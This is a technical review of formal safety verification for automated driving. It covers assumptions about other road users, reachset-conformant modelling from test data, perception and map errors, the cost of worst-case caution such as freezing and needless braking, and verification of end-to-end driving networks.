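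Showing that a plan was safe against all lawful behaviour is not a complete defence, even legally. Nyberg and colleagues point out that all road users have a duty of care, regardless of who has the right of way. Koschi and colleagues read the Vienna Convention as requiring drivers to take precautions when pedestrians break the rules. An ego vehicle may therefore share the blame for hitting a careless pedestrian it could easily have avoided.

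More recent systems still depend on other road users obeying the rules. *SanDRA* guarantees collision-free motion only while others follow the assumed traffic rules, and Nyberg and colleagues cover only those hidden road users who comply with the rules.

### Covering foreseeable mistakes

A developer can widen the assumptions to include common mistakes without including everything physically possible, as SPOT does with its 20% margin for speeding. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calls for assumptions that are "reasonable and foreseeable". Planning for the worst case would require long gaps that disrupt traffic and annoy other drivers. The acceptable balance may differ by country.

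*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data According to Assumptions* (2023) derives limits on other road users' behavior from traffic data. If a change in a quantity, such as sideways speed or braking, could bring another road user closer to the ego vehicle, the paper sets a bound on the values that the ego vehicle should expect. Limits based on data can cover habits that the law forbids, but some drivers will still exceed them. If a limit covers 99.9% of drivers, a vehicle that encounters 1,000 cars a day will meet, on average, one driver a day who exceeds it.

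The ego vehicle therefore also needs a way to respond when someone breaks even the wider assumptions. Many planners then follow the fail-safe trajectory that they stored in the previous cycle. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors*, object that this trajectory was safe only under the assumptions that have just failed. Their planner chooses among three responses:

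1. It first computes an efficient plan that accepts a small probability of collision. The vehicle carries out the first step only if a trajectory that is safe against all expected behaviour will still exist afterwards.
2. If that check fails, the planner looks for a trajectory from the present state that is safe against all expected behaviour.
3. If there is no such trajectory, it minimizes the probability of a collision.

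Benciolini and colleagues tested the new planner in two CommonRoad scenarios. In one, based on traffic on an American motorway, the cars ahead brake harder than the planner's model allows, and after two seconds no guaranteed safe trajectory remains. The planner brakes and steers left, as several of the recorded drivers did. A planner with a stored fail-safe trajectory brakes in the middle of its lane.

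The new planner was also faster in this scenario, taking 10 milliseconds per cycle compared with 23. Its driving cost, which measures control effort and deviation from the desired motion rather than safety, was only about 2% lower. The comparison illustrates how the two responses differ, but two scenarios are too few to show how many collisions the new planner would prevent.

Minimizing the probability of a collision can increase the expected harm. Benciolini and colleagues compare a trajectory with a 40% probability of collision and a severity of 10% with one that has a 30% probability and a severity of 20%. The second is less likely to end in a crash, but its expected harm (probability times severity) is 6%, compared with 4% for the first. Their planner could minimize expected harm instead, but they consider the balance between the two aims an ethical question as well as a technical one.

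## Whether the models and the sensors contain what really happens

A verified plan can end in a collision even if all other road users obey the law. The ego vehicle may brake more weakly than its model allows, or another car may be closer than the sensors indicate. The proof applies to the real drive only if the sets used in the calculation contain the vehicle's real behaviour and the real state of its surroundings.

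*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) ranks formal methods behind simulation and road tests for the realism of their models. It attributes this to the difficulty of scaling formal methods to large, detailed models. A verifier therefore has to use a simple model and allow for its errors. The table below shows how much some common errors matter.

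| Possible error | Effect |
|---|---|
| The brakes respond 0.14 s late | At 30 m/s, the car travels another 4.2 m before it slows down |
| The road offers less grip | From 15 m/s, stopping takes 28 m at 4 m/s² instead of 14 m at 8 m/s² |
| The car drifts off its planned path | A 1.8 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side |
| The sensors overestimate the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s | At 30 m/s, R_G1 accepts a gap that is 2.9 m too short |
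| The software assigns the wrong class to an object | The prediction uses the wrong limits on speed and acceleration |
| The map is wrong | The prediction may exclude places that others can lawfully enter |
| The sensors miss an object | The verifier makes no prediction for it |

### Reachset conformance

Suppose S is the real vehicle and M is its model. M is reachset-conformant to S if, for every time step k, every initial state and every sequence of control inputs,

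R_k(S) ⊆ R_k(M)

R_k is the set of all outputs, such as positions and speeds, that are possible at step k. If the model's set avoids an obstacle, the vehicle's smaller set avoids it too. The idea goes back to Althoff and Dolan's *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models for the Safety Verification*, which allowed for sensor noise, uncertain friction and uncertain initial states when verifying an automated car's manoeuvres.

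Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare this relation with two stricter ones:

| Relation | What the model must be able to produce | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every real output at each instant, taken separately | Safety at each instant, such as freedom from collisions |
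| Trace conformance | Every real sequence of outputs as one trajectory | Also LTL formulas about the outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Every real sequence of outputs together with the internal states | Also properties of the internal states |

Reachset conformance is enough for a collision check, but proving that a plan obeys a rule that relates what happens at different times, such as the stop-sign rule, generally requires trace conformance.

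An older approach measures how close the outputs of two systems are. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) expresses this closeness as an MTL formula, so that existing tools can search for a test in which the outputs of the model and the implementation differ too much.

### Finding the smallest sufficient sets

Nobody can derive a car's deviations from its model by calculation alone, so researchers identify them from recorded tests. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the modelling in three steps, which follow the recording of the tests:

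1. Choose a simple model that predicts the typical behaviour.
2. Add error terms to it. Disturbances change the motion itself, and measurement noise changes only the recorded values. Each term may take any value within a bounded set.
3. Find the bounds that give the smallest reachable sets while these sets still contain every measurement. With suitably shaped sets, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

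Suppose a car brakes from 15 m/s after a command to slow down at 6 m/s², and a recorder stores its speed every half second. The simple model subtracts 3 m/s per step and adds a disturbance w:

v_{k+1} = v_k − 3 + w_k

Three test runs produce the following speeds in m/s:

| Time | Model with w = 0 | Run A | Run B | Run C | Reachable speeds with w from −0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 to 12.3 |
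| 1.0 s | 9.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 to 9.6 |
| 1.5 s | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 to 6.9 |

After k steps, the disturbances can add up to k times their limits. Run B is 0.3 m/s faster than the model after one step, so the upper limit must be at least 0.3 m/s. Run C is 0.2 m/s slower after one step, so the lower limit must be at most −0.2 m/s. Limits of −0.2 and 0.3 m/s also cover all the other measurements.

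With w = 0.3 at every step, the car slows down at 5.4 m/s² and needs 20.8 metres to stop, compared with 18.8 metres in the model without errors. This assumes that the limits hold until the car stops, but the recordings end after 1.5 seconds.

The model is reachset-conformant to the three runs but cannot reproduce run A as a single trajectory. Between 0.5 and 1 second, run A loses only 2.5 m/s, which requires w = 0.5. To achieve trace conformance, one can compare each measured speed with the model's prediction from the previous measured speed. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) calls this difference the one-step residual. The example's nine residuals lie between −0.3 and 0.5. With these wider limits on w, the car may brake at only 5 m/s² and need 22.5 metres to stop.

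The result also depends on how much of the deviation one attributes to the sensor. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, disturbances between −0.13 and 0.2 are enough for reachset conformance, and the stopping distance falls to 20.1 metres. But disturbances accumulate over time and sensor noise does not, so if the sensor was accurate and the brakes were weak, this smaller disturbance set would be too optimistic for a longer stop.

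The drawback of trace conformance is not always this large. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff identified each of their models of a simulated quadrotor drone from 200 test runs. The trace-conformant models had sets only about 1% larger than the reachset-conformant ones, which reproduced none of the new runs as complete trajectories. Simulation conformance enlarged the sets by about two thirds. If a car's dynamics behave similarly, a developer who wants to verify rule compliance as well as collision avoidance would lose little by choosing trace conformance.

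*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that safety carries over from the model to the real system only if the verifier's algorithm over-approximates the reachable sets at least as much as the algorithm used for identification. Otherwise, the verifier's tighter sets could exclude a measurement that the identification algorithm's larger sets contained.

### Results from a real car and a brake test bench

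Schürmann, Heß and colleagues, in *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, tested a model with four states against an automated Volkswagen Passat. The car made the same lane change five times at 10 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s². They also tested the model against 480 simulated runs of a vehicle model with 29 states, at speeds from 10 to 25 m/s and sideways accelerations of up to 4 m/s². They required trace conformance and enlarged the bounds until the model could reproduce every run:

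| Error term | Real car, 5 runs | Detailed simulation, 480 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured position, along each axis | ±2.5 cm | ±2.5 cm |
| Measured direction of travel | ±0.3° | ±0.25° |
| Measured speed | ±0.075 m/s | ±0.075 m/s |
| Acceleration | ±0.03 m/s² | ±0.1 m/s² |
| Steering angle | ±0.5° | ±0.5° |

Even small errors within these bounds add up. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travelling at 10 m/s, a constant steering error of 0.5° causes a sideways acceleration of about 0.3 m/s², which would put the car roughly 0.6 metres off course after two seconds if nothing corrected it. Schürmann and colleagues therefore designed feedback controllers for short manoeuvres and computed the reachable sets of the controlled vehicle in advance. Each two-second manoeuvre begins within 20 centimetres of its reference position and provably ends within the same tolerance, provided the errors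 stay within their bounds.

The acceleration bound is more than three times as large in the simulations as in the real drives, probably because the simulations included faster and sharper manoeuvres, in which the simple model is less accurate. Steering errors in the simulations also grew with speed. Bounds from a few gentle drives may therefore be too small for the manoeuvres that matter most. In the BMW experiments described earlier, a fail-safe trajectory reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², more than twice the value in the Passat's lane changes.

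Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, describe a larger set of drives with a Passat from the same research centre. The car made single lane changes, two kinds of double lane change and slalom runs, each five times. The 20 drives covered about 3 kilometres in less than five minutes of driving, all at 10 m/s. Rausch and Oehlerking assumed measurement errors of 5 centimetres in position and 0.5° in orientation. Their program begins with a model with small disturbances. Whenever a measurement falls outside the reachable set, the program enlarges the disturbances that contribute to the mismatch and repeats the check.

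Some published bounds are derived without data from a real vehicle. *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor* (2022) runs a linear and a nonlinear vehicle model for one time step from many starting states and uses the differences between them to estimate a disturbance set. This set accounts for the error introduced by simplifying the nonlinear model to the linear one, but not for any difference between the nonlinear model and the car.

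Lützow, Urbano and colleagues studied a car's brake. On their test bench, the brake slowed a rotating mass from the equivalent of 100 km/h, and its hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond. Across eight runs, they varied the temperature and whether the disc was dry, wet or corroded. They used six of the runs to identify one model with error bounds, whereas a conventional approach would fit a separate model to each of 96 combinations of conditions. The model's reachable sets also contained the two runs they had held back.

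The researchers then doubled the gain of the pressure controller, as a software update might. In a new run, the pressure rose faster, and for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it was outside the old model's reachable sets. They had to enlarge the bound on the pressure dynamics from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque measurement from 0.27 to 0.73, in the model's units. A safety proof that relied on the old bounds would no longer have applied to the updated brake.

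A car has many components, often from different suppliers. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues proved that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Engineers can therefore test brakes and steering separately. However, the combined model's reachable sets are usually larger than those of a model fitted to the whole system, so the verifier will reject more plans.

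### What a finite number of tests can show

Measurements inside the reachable set cannot prove that a model is conformant, because a later one may fall outside, and a single such measurement proves that the model is not conformant. Suppose the car in the braking example makes a fourth stop, this time on a wet road, and is still travelling at 12.7 m/s after half a second. Nothing in the three dry runs suggested this would happen, but the speed is outside the predicted range of 11.8 to 12.3 m/s.

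Rausch and Oehlerking try to choose informative tests. Their program fits a statistical model to the previous results and selects the next test where a failure seems likely or where little is known. The same model estimates the probability that a further random test would fail. They warn that this estimate depends on assumptions about how far one test result applies to similar situations. Changing these assumptions can produce any value between 0 and 1 from the same tests.

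Scenario optimization gives a bound with fewer assumptions. The braking example has two unknown numbers, the lower and the upper limit of the disturbance. Suppose that the three recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have occurred in any order. The next run falls outside the old sets only if including it would change one of the limits. At most two of the four runs can have this effect, so the probability that the next run is one of them is at most 2/4. In general, for d unknown numbers and n test runs,

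expected coverage ≥ 1 − d / (n + 1)

Coverage is the probability that an entire new run stays inside the reachable sets. The bound is an average over all the data sets one might have recorded.

For the brake, the researchers identified six bounds from six runs, so the formula guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. They acknowledge that useful guarantees would require many more runs. The formula requires 599 runs for 99% coverage and about 60,000 for 99.99%. Online verification was supposed to avoid endless test driving, but this method still requires some of it. However, these tests only have to cover how the vehicle responds to its controls, which involves far fewer variables than traffic does.

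A stronger version of the bound applies, with a stated confidence, to the particular data set one has. In an example by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, a pendulum model with five unknown numbers has a coverage of at least 95% after 500 recorded runs, with a confidence above 99.9999%.

Conformal prediction provides similar guarantees by holding back some of the runs. The developer identifies the sets from the remaining runs, then enlarges them until they cover enough of the runs held back. In the quadrotor simulations, both methods had about the same average coverage, but scenario optimization was more reliable because it used all 200 runs for its guarantee. Its coverage was at least 90% in all 50 repetitions, whereas the coverage of conformal prediction fell below 90% in up to 12.

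*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses statistics to test directly whether temporal-logic properties hold with similar probability in two systems, and limits how often the test gives a wrong answer.

All these guarantees assume that future drives resemble the recorded ones. If engineers choose the test manoeuvres, the calculated coverage applies to drives chosen in the same way, which may differ from ordinary traffic. All eight brake runs used the same commanded pressure, so they provide no statistical guarantee for gentler or repeated braking. Worn tyres, a new brake pad or a software update can also break the assumption. *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (2024) addresses one such change, the degradation or failure of actuators.

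When conditions have changed and no new data exist, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend enlarging the error sets by a margin based on engineering judgment. They state that this gives no statistical guarantee until new measurements are available.

### Errors in what the vehicle perceives

Modelling measurement errors as bounded works for objects that the sensors have detected. Suppose the vehicle knows another car's position to within 0.5 metres and its speed to within 1 m/s. The verifier can start its prediction from every combination of position and speed within these bounds. After three seconds, the predicted set of positions extends 3.5 metres further at each end than it would with perfect measurements.

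Real sensor errors do not always stay within a predictable range. In the recordings by Schürmann and colleagues, the position error sometimes changed abruptly because the GPS signal jumped. The errors still stayed within the chosen bounds, but five drives are weak evidence of how large a jump to expect.

Neural networks that interpret camera images can also produce sets instead of single answers. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the identification method from moving systems to networks that estimate quantities or assign classes. For example, a network could output "pedestrian or cyclist, 24 to 26 metres away" instead of "pedestrian, 25 metres away". The set would contain the truth with a guaranteed probability. The verifier could then combine the predictions for both classes.

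This would help when a stationary cyclist looks like a pedestrian. With the pedestrian acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² that Koschi and colleagues used, the predicted set reaches 1.2 metres after two seconds, but a cyclist who sets off at 1.5 m/s² would be 3 metres away by then.

A proof that a motion plan avoids collisions requires the sets for all relevant objects to be correct at once. If each set has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all the sets are correct in a scene with 20 objects is only about 82%.

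The verifier cannot allow for an undetected object as it does for measurement error, because there is no measurement of the object. The phantoms used for hidden traffic do not help either, since programs place them only where something blocks the view, whereas the vehicle has a clear view of the undetected object's location and wrongly treats it as empty. If the verifier allowed for an undetected person at every visible point of the road, the ego vehicle could not move.

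Developers can still estimate how often a detector misses objects by comparing its output with carefully labelled recordings. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000, they would need it to detect about 300,000 independent pedestrians without a miss. Misses may also cluster in fog or darkness. Even a very low miss rate would make the collision guarantee probabilistic.

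A working camera can still miss a pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the usual safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers component failures but not risks that arise while everything works as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, sets the goal of minimizing both known and unknown unsafe situations, but it does not supply the bounds a proof would need.

Map errors can make a prediction too large, as the missing cycle lanes did on the drives near Munich, or too small. If a map wrongly marks a two-way street as one-way, the verifier excludes oncoming traffic until an oncoming car appears, and by then it may be too late to stop.

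### Checking rules with imprecise data

Measurement errors can also make it uncertain whether a vehicle has obeyed a rule. Suppose another car cuts in, and the sensors measure the start of the manoeuvre to within 0.2 seconds. To be certain of meeting the three-second limit in R_G1, the ego vehicle has to restore a safe distance within 2.8 seconds of the recorded start.

For many formulas, a monitor can compare the robustness value with the possible error. If a plan stays 2 km/h below the speed limit but the speed may be wrong by 3 km/h, the result is uncertain. Ody (2017), in *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information*, found no useful robustness value for a motorway logic that describes how cars occupy and reserve sections of lanes. The basic statements in this logic are either true or false.

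Ody's method assumes that recorded positions may be wrong by up to δ and recorded times by up to ε. It translates the recording and the rule into a formula about real numbers. An algorithm can then decide whether the rule holds at every moment for all recordings within these limits. For example, if the sections reserved by two cars are 1.5 metres apart and each position may be wrong by up to 1 metre, the method cannot confirm that the sections never overlap.

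The method considers errors only for the cars in the recording, so it cannot allow for a car that the sensors missed.

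## How much caution worst-case checking costs

Every margin for sensor errors, weak brakes or hidden traffic enlarges the sets that the ego vehicle must avoid. If these sets cover every way forward, the vehicle brakes or stays where it is, even when a human driver would have continued safely. Critics of worst-case checking object that this will happen too often for the method to be practical.

### The freezing problem

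*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this failure in robots that move through crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then freezes or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, which can themselves be dangerous. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reports a run in which the robot hit a wall while moving to make way for people.

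According to Trautman, better predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem, because even if the robot knew every path exactly, a group walking shoulder to shoulder could leave it no gap. People get through crowds because they make room for one another. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it.

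Merging into dense traffic poses a similar problem. Suppose the ego vehicle plans a lane change on a slow motorway. All vehicles are 5 metres long and travel at 10 m/s, and the gaps in the next lane are 20 metres long. Every car can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The prediction has to allow for the car behind the gap accelerating while the car ahead of the gap brakes. Positions in the table are measured from the current position of the rear car's front bumper.

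| Time | Furthest position of the car behind (front bumper) | Nearest position of the car ahead (rear bumper) | Space that is certain to be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 12.5 m | 27.5 m | 15 m |
| 1.5 s | 20.6 m | 29.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 30 m | 0 m |

After 1.7 seconds, the ego vehicle no longer fits into the space. A three-second lane change would need an initial gap of 47.5 metres, even with no safety distance at either end. If every gap is 20 metres long, the predicted sets close them all, and the ego vehicle has to stay in its lane until the traffic thins out.

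Human drivers often start a lane change before they can be sure of completing it. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) describes how drivers move slightly towards the next lane so that others leave extra space. A worst-case prediction cannot rely on this response, because it also has to cover a driver who closes the gap.

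### A test on commuter traffic

Pek and Althoff provide the best evidence that worst-case checking need not make a vehicle too cautious to drive. On the afternoon of 13 March 2019, they recorded four drives in a BMW 7 Series along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, two in each direction. The drives averaged 23 minutes. A human drove the car, and they ran their verifier on the recordings afterwards, using the driver's current control input as the intended trajectory.

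At every check, the verifier looked for a fail-safe trajectory covering the next five seconds. If it found none, an automated vehicle would have had to follow the fail-safe trajectory from an earlier check. The published results are for the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand and considered 47 justified.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Share of its group |
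|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | **47** | |
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | 55.3% |
| Data about the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | 38.3% |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | 6.4% |
| **Unjustified** | **54** | |
| The prediction did not include priority rules | 33 | 61.1% |
| The solver failed to find an existing solution | 14 | 25.9% |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | 13.0% |

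In one of the priority cases, the driver began to turn right, and the prediction allowed an oncoming car to turn left into the same lane. All seven map failures came from one situation, in which the car ahead turned into a parking area. The map contained no lanes there, so the program assumed this car could drive anywhere.

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. At the average speed of 12.3 m/s, that is a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², which many passengers would probably feel. Pek and Althoff, however, believe that passengers would not have noticed it immediately.

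The 1.64% failure rate is per check, and one intervention can span several checks. If the drive took the average 23 minutes, the verifier ran about 4.5 times per second, so 1.75 seconds correspond to about eight checks. The 54 unjustified failures would then make up at least seven interventions, or one every 2.4 kilometres. If each failure was a separate intervention, there would have been one every 26 seconds. Either rate is far from freezing, but passengers might still find it annoying.

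The "justified" group includes 18 cases in which the verifier was right to reject the plan because the data were too uncertain, but the road may have been clear. If these also count as needless braking, the total rises to 72 of 101.

Recordings cannot show how traffic would have responded to the interventions. After a failed check, the human driver continued as before, so the next check started from the car's recorded position and speed. If the car had braked, it might have restored a safe distance and avoided further failures. But another driver might also have moved into the gap ahead and caused new failures, and the driver behind would have had to react.

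The route was also favourable. The driver had the right of way on most of the roads, so the car seldom had to find a gap in other traffic, which is when freezing is most likely. The study is therefore evidence that a verified vehicle can keep up with ordinary traffic on main roads, but it barely tested whether one could merge into dense traffic.

### Intervening as late as possible

A vehicle with a fail-safe trajectory doesn't need a proof that its whole intended trajectory is safe. Brüdigam and colleagues simulated the effect of this on a three-lane motorway, where the ego vehicle, driving at 27 m/s, approaches a car driving at 20 m/s. A planner that applied worst-case predictions to its entire plan never overtook the slower car.

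The combined planner first computes an optimistic plan, which allows up to a 20% probability of entering the safety area around another vehicle at each step. The ego vehicle carries out the first step only if a fail-safe trajectory will still exist afterwards. With this planner, the ego vehicle overtakes and keeps its speed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drawbacks of worst-case planning, because the worst-case planner was not designed to look for opportunities to overtake.

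In a second scenario, a car makes an emergency stop and another swerves around it into the middle lane. The optimistic planner on its own causes a collision. With the fail-safe check, the ego vehicle abandons its lane change, returns to the right-hand lane and overtakes later. The combined planner also completed 1,000 simulations from random starting positions without a collision.

Intervening late preserves the worst-case guarantee but can make the ride uncomfortable, because a vehicle that waits until the last moment has to brake or swerve harder than one that slows down early. It may also alternate between an overly optimistic plan and its fallback. Brüdigam and colleagues reduce this effect by making the optimistic planner less aggressive.

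Late intervention does not solve the merging problem either. The ego vehicle can move towards the next lane while it still has a safe way back, but the verifier must find enough space between the predicted occupancy sets of the other vehicles before the ego vehicle commits to the merge.

### Assuming more about other drivers

Adding right-of-way rules to the prediction could have prevented up to 33 of the 54 unjustified failures near Munich. The remaining 21 failures would be 0.34% of all checks. But then the proof would no longer cover drivers who fail to give way.

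Another remedy is to consider how other drivers respond to each other. In the merging example, the two predicted sets meet after two seconds, but the real cars would meet that soon only if the one behind the gap accelerated at full power into a car that was braking hard. Two lawful drivers would not do this, so an interaction-aware prediction could exclude the combination. It would have to predict the cars jointly, which takes more computation than predicting each separately.

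Brüdigam and colleagues include a simple form of interaction in their sets. A car behind the ego vehicle may change lanes to pass it but may not run into it. If they also assumed that the car behind a gap stops accelerating once the ego vehicle signals, the ego vehicle in the example would fit into the gap for 2.5 seconds instead of 1.7. This stronger assumption has some legal basis where a lane ends and German drivers must let each other in alternately, but elsewhere it depends on drivers' courtesy.

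### Learning what a driver is likely to do

The predicted area can also be smaller if it accounts only for the kind of behaviour a road user has shown so far. In *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate another car's acceleration and the curvature of its path from the last five measurements, which cover about one second. They enclose these values in a small set, add a margin and compute where the car could go if its acceleration and curvature stay within the enlarged set.

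They tested the method on a simulated 30-second drive. Of 1,500 predicted sets, 89.13% contained the car's actual position:

| Prediction horizon | Sets that contained the car |
|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 100% |
| 1 s | 90.67% |
| 1.6 s | 81.33% |
| 2 s | 76.67% |

Most errors occurred when the car changed from one manoeuvre to another. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues do not consider these errors critical, because the program corrects the prediction at the next update. But they are critical for a fail-safe trajectory, because the induction proof behind online verification requires old predictions to remain valid.

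Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, found a similar trade-off. They sorted recordings of pedestrians at an intersection in Tianjin, China, by behaviour, such as crossing to the left or not crossing, and predicted each new pedestrian's movement using only recordings of the same behaviour. In one scene, the predicted set of positions for a pedestrian crossing to the right had about a fifth of the area of the set based on all behaviours. On held-out recordings, the smaller sets contained the pedestrian's true position about 91% of the time at longer horizons, against 98% for the larger sets. The safety guarantee also requires the program to identify each pedestrian's behaviour correctly.

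### Two plans with the same beginning

Contingency planning prepares for several possible futures without choosing between them immediately. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compute two trajectories that are identical for the first 0.4 seconds. After that, one follows an efficient path based on the most likely behaviour of other road users, while the other avoids their predicted sets. The ego vehicle drives the shared part and replans before it has to commit to either.

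The program bases its predicted sets on observed behaviour. It initially assumes that another car accelerates or brakes at no more than 0.2 m/s², widens this range whenever it observes a higher value, and never narrows it.

The researchers tested the method in a motorway scene in which another car changes lanes, pauses and then abruptly cuts in. They varied the initial distance and ran each planner 33 times.

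| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average speed | Smallest distance to another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trajectories, most likely predictions only | 27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Two trajectories, worst-case sets | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| One trajectory, learned sets | 0% | 14.28 m/s | 5.61 m |
| Two trajectories, learned sets | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

The two-trajectory planner was 23% faster with learned sets than with worst-case sets. The single-trajectory planner was the slowest of the four, so learned sets alone did not produce this gain, although that planner also used a different solver. All 33 runs are variations of one scene, so they cannot show how often the faster planner would collide in ordinary traffic.

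The length of the shared segment also matters. At a simulated intersection, a segment of 1.6 seconds or more made the ego vehicle slow down until the other driver's intention was clear. A shorter segment let it commit earlier but could leave less room if the other driver acted unexpectedly. Noisier sensor data also reduced the advantage. When Yang and colleagues increased the variance of the measurement noise tenfold in the motorway scene, the average speed fell to 15.9 m/s, about the same as with worst-case sets and normal noise.

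Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only while other drivers stay within the learned sets. Suppose a car has driven steadily so far, and the program still uses its initial acceleration range of 0.2 m/s². Without measurement errors, the predicted set extends 0.4 metres behind the car's expected position after two seconds. If the car instead brakes at 5 m/s², it will be 10 metres behind that position. The program widens the set as soon as it observes the braking, but by then a safe trajectory may no longer exist.

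### When braking causes harm

Needless braking can cause a collision. When Pek and Althoff's program plans a fail-safe trajectory in the current lane, it ignores the vehicles behind because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. The German motorway recordings showed that many drivers do not keep that distance.

Suppose a driver follows the ego vehicle at 15 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² for 1.75 seconds, it slows by 7 m/s and the gap shrinks to 3 metres. If it brakes to a standstill, the cars collide, because the following driver would have needed a gap of 15 metres. This driver was too close, but the collision would not have happened without the braking. The ego vehicle's operator might also share the blame if the vehicle braked hard without a compelling reason.

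A vehicle that stops and does not move again blocks the lane, and other drivers may have to cross into oncoming traffic to pass it. A collision check on the ego vehicle's own plan does not cover this risk.

Crash data from deployed vehicles could help measure the harm from needless braking, but a high proportion of rear-end collisions would not prove it. If automated vehicles cause fewer crashes of other kinds, rear-end collisions will make up a larger share of the total even if they are no more frequent. A sound comparison would need the number of rear-end collisions per kilometre for automated and human-driven cars on similar roads. It would also need records of why each automated vehicle braked, to separate needless braking from braking that prevented a worse crash.

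## What remains proved when perception and planning are one network

An online verifier needs a plan and a description of the scene to check it against. In a conventional vehicle, separate perception software supplies that description as a list of road users with their positions and speeds. An end-to-end network maps sensor data to a motion plan, or directly to steering and braking commands, and can drive without producing such a list.

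Marco Pavone, who leads research on automated vehicles at NVIDIA, said in March 2025 that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Compositional verification means checking each component separately and combining the results. For example, engineers can bound the errors of the perception software and then verify the planner for all errors within those bounds. They can't do this for a single network because it has no boundary between perception and planning where such bounds could be stated.

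### Three claims about safety

| Claim | What a proof would have to cover | With a learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| This plan is safe, given this description of the scene | One plan and all lawful behaviour of the listed road users | Still provable |
| This planner always produces safe plans | Every plan the network could produce from any sensor data | Requires a proof about the network itself |
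| This vehicle is safe on the road | Also the sensors, the map, the brakes and the real behaviour of others | Not provable for any planner, only supported by evidence |

A proof that a single plan obeys the traffic rules remains valid when perception and planning are one network, because it uses no property of the planner. It still depends on assumptions about the scene, the vehicle and other road users.

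Developers who cannot prove that the planner is always safe can still use the induction proof behind online verification, which covers the planner and its safety layer together.

Even with a hand-written planner, it was impossible to prove that the whole vehicle obeys the traffic rules, because no proof can establish that the sensors have detected everyone. End-to-end driving adds the problem of where the checker gets its description of the scene.

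### What the network gives the checker

End-to-end networks differ in their outputs. NVIDIA describes systems that turn sensor input into a trajectory, which a verifier can check as it would any other trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a pure end-to-end system that turns raw pixels into steering commands.

Control commands can be enough for a collision check. If the network issues new steering and braking commands every 0.1 seconds, the verifier can calculate where they will take the ego vehicle by the next cycle, about 1.5 metres ahead at 15 m/s, and look for a fail-safe trajectory from there. Checking rules about future behaviour requires more information. After a cut-in, the verifier can establish from the current commands that the vehicle can still restore a safe distance within three seconds, but not that it will do so.

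Some networks output detections as well as a plan. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving model outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. It also passes embeddings (lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training) between its parts. A plan can therefore reflect something missing from the object list, or fail to account for something on it.

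The proof holds regardless of how the plan was produced, provided the object list is complete. *SanDRA*, for example, assumes that the predicted areas of all obstacles are given, so it cannot reject a plan because of a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

Engineers can misread a test if they don't know what caused the network's plan. The network might list a pedestrian among its detections but brake only because of a red light behind the pedestrian. The detection and the plan would both look correct, yet the network might not brake for the same pedestrian when the light is green.

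A detection may also come with a confidence score instead of an error bound. The verifier cannot determine from "pedestrian, 97%" whether the position is accurate to within half a metre, so developers have to derive such bounds from labelled data.

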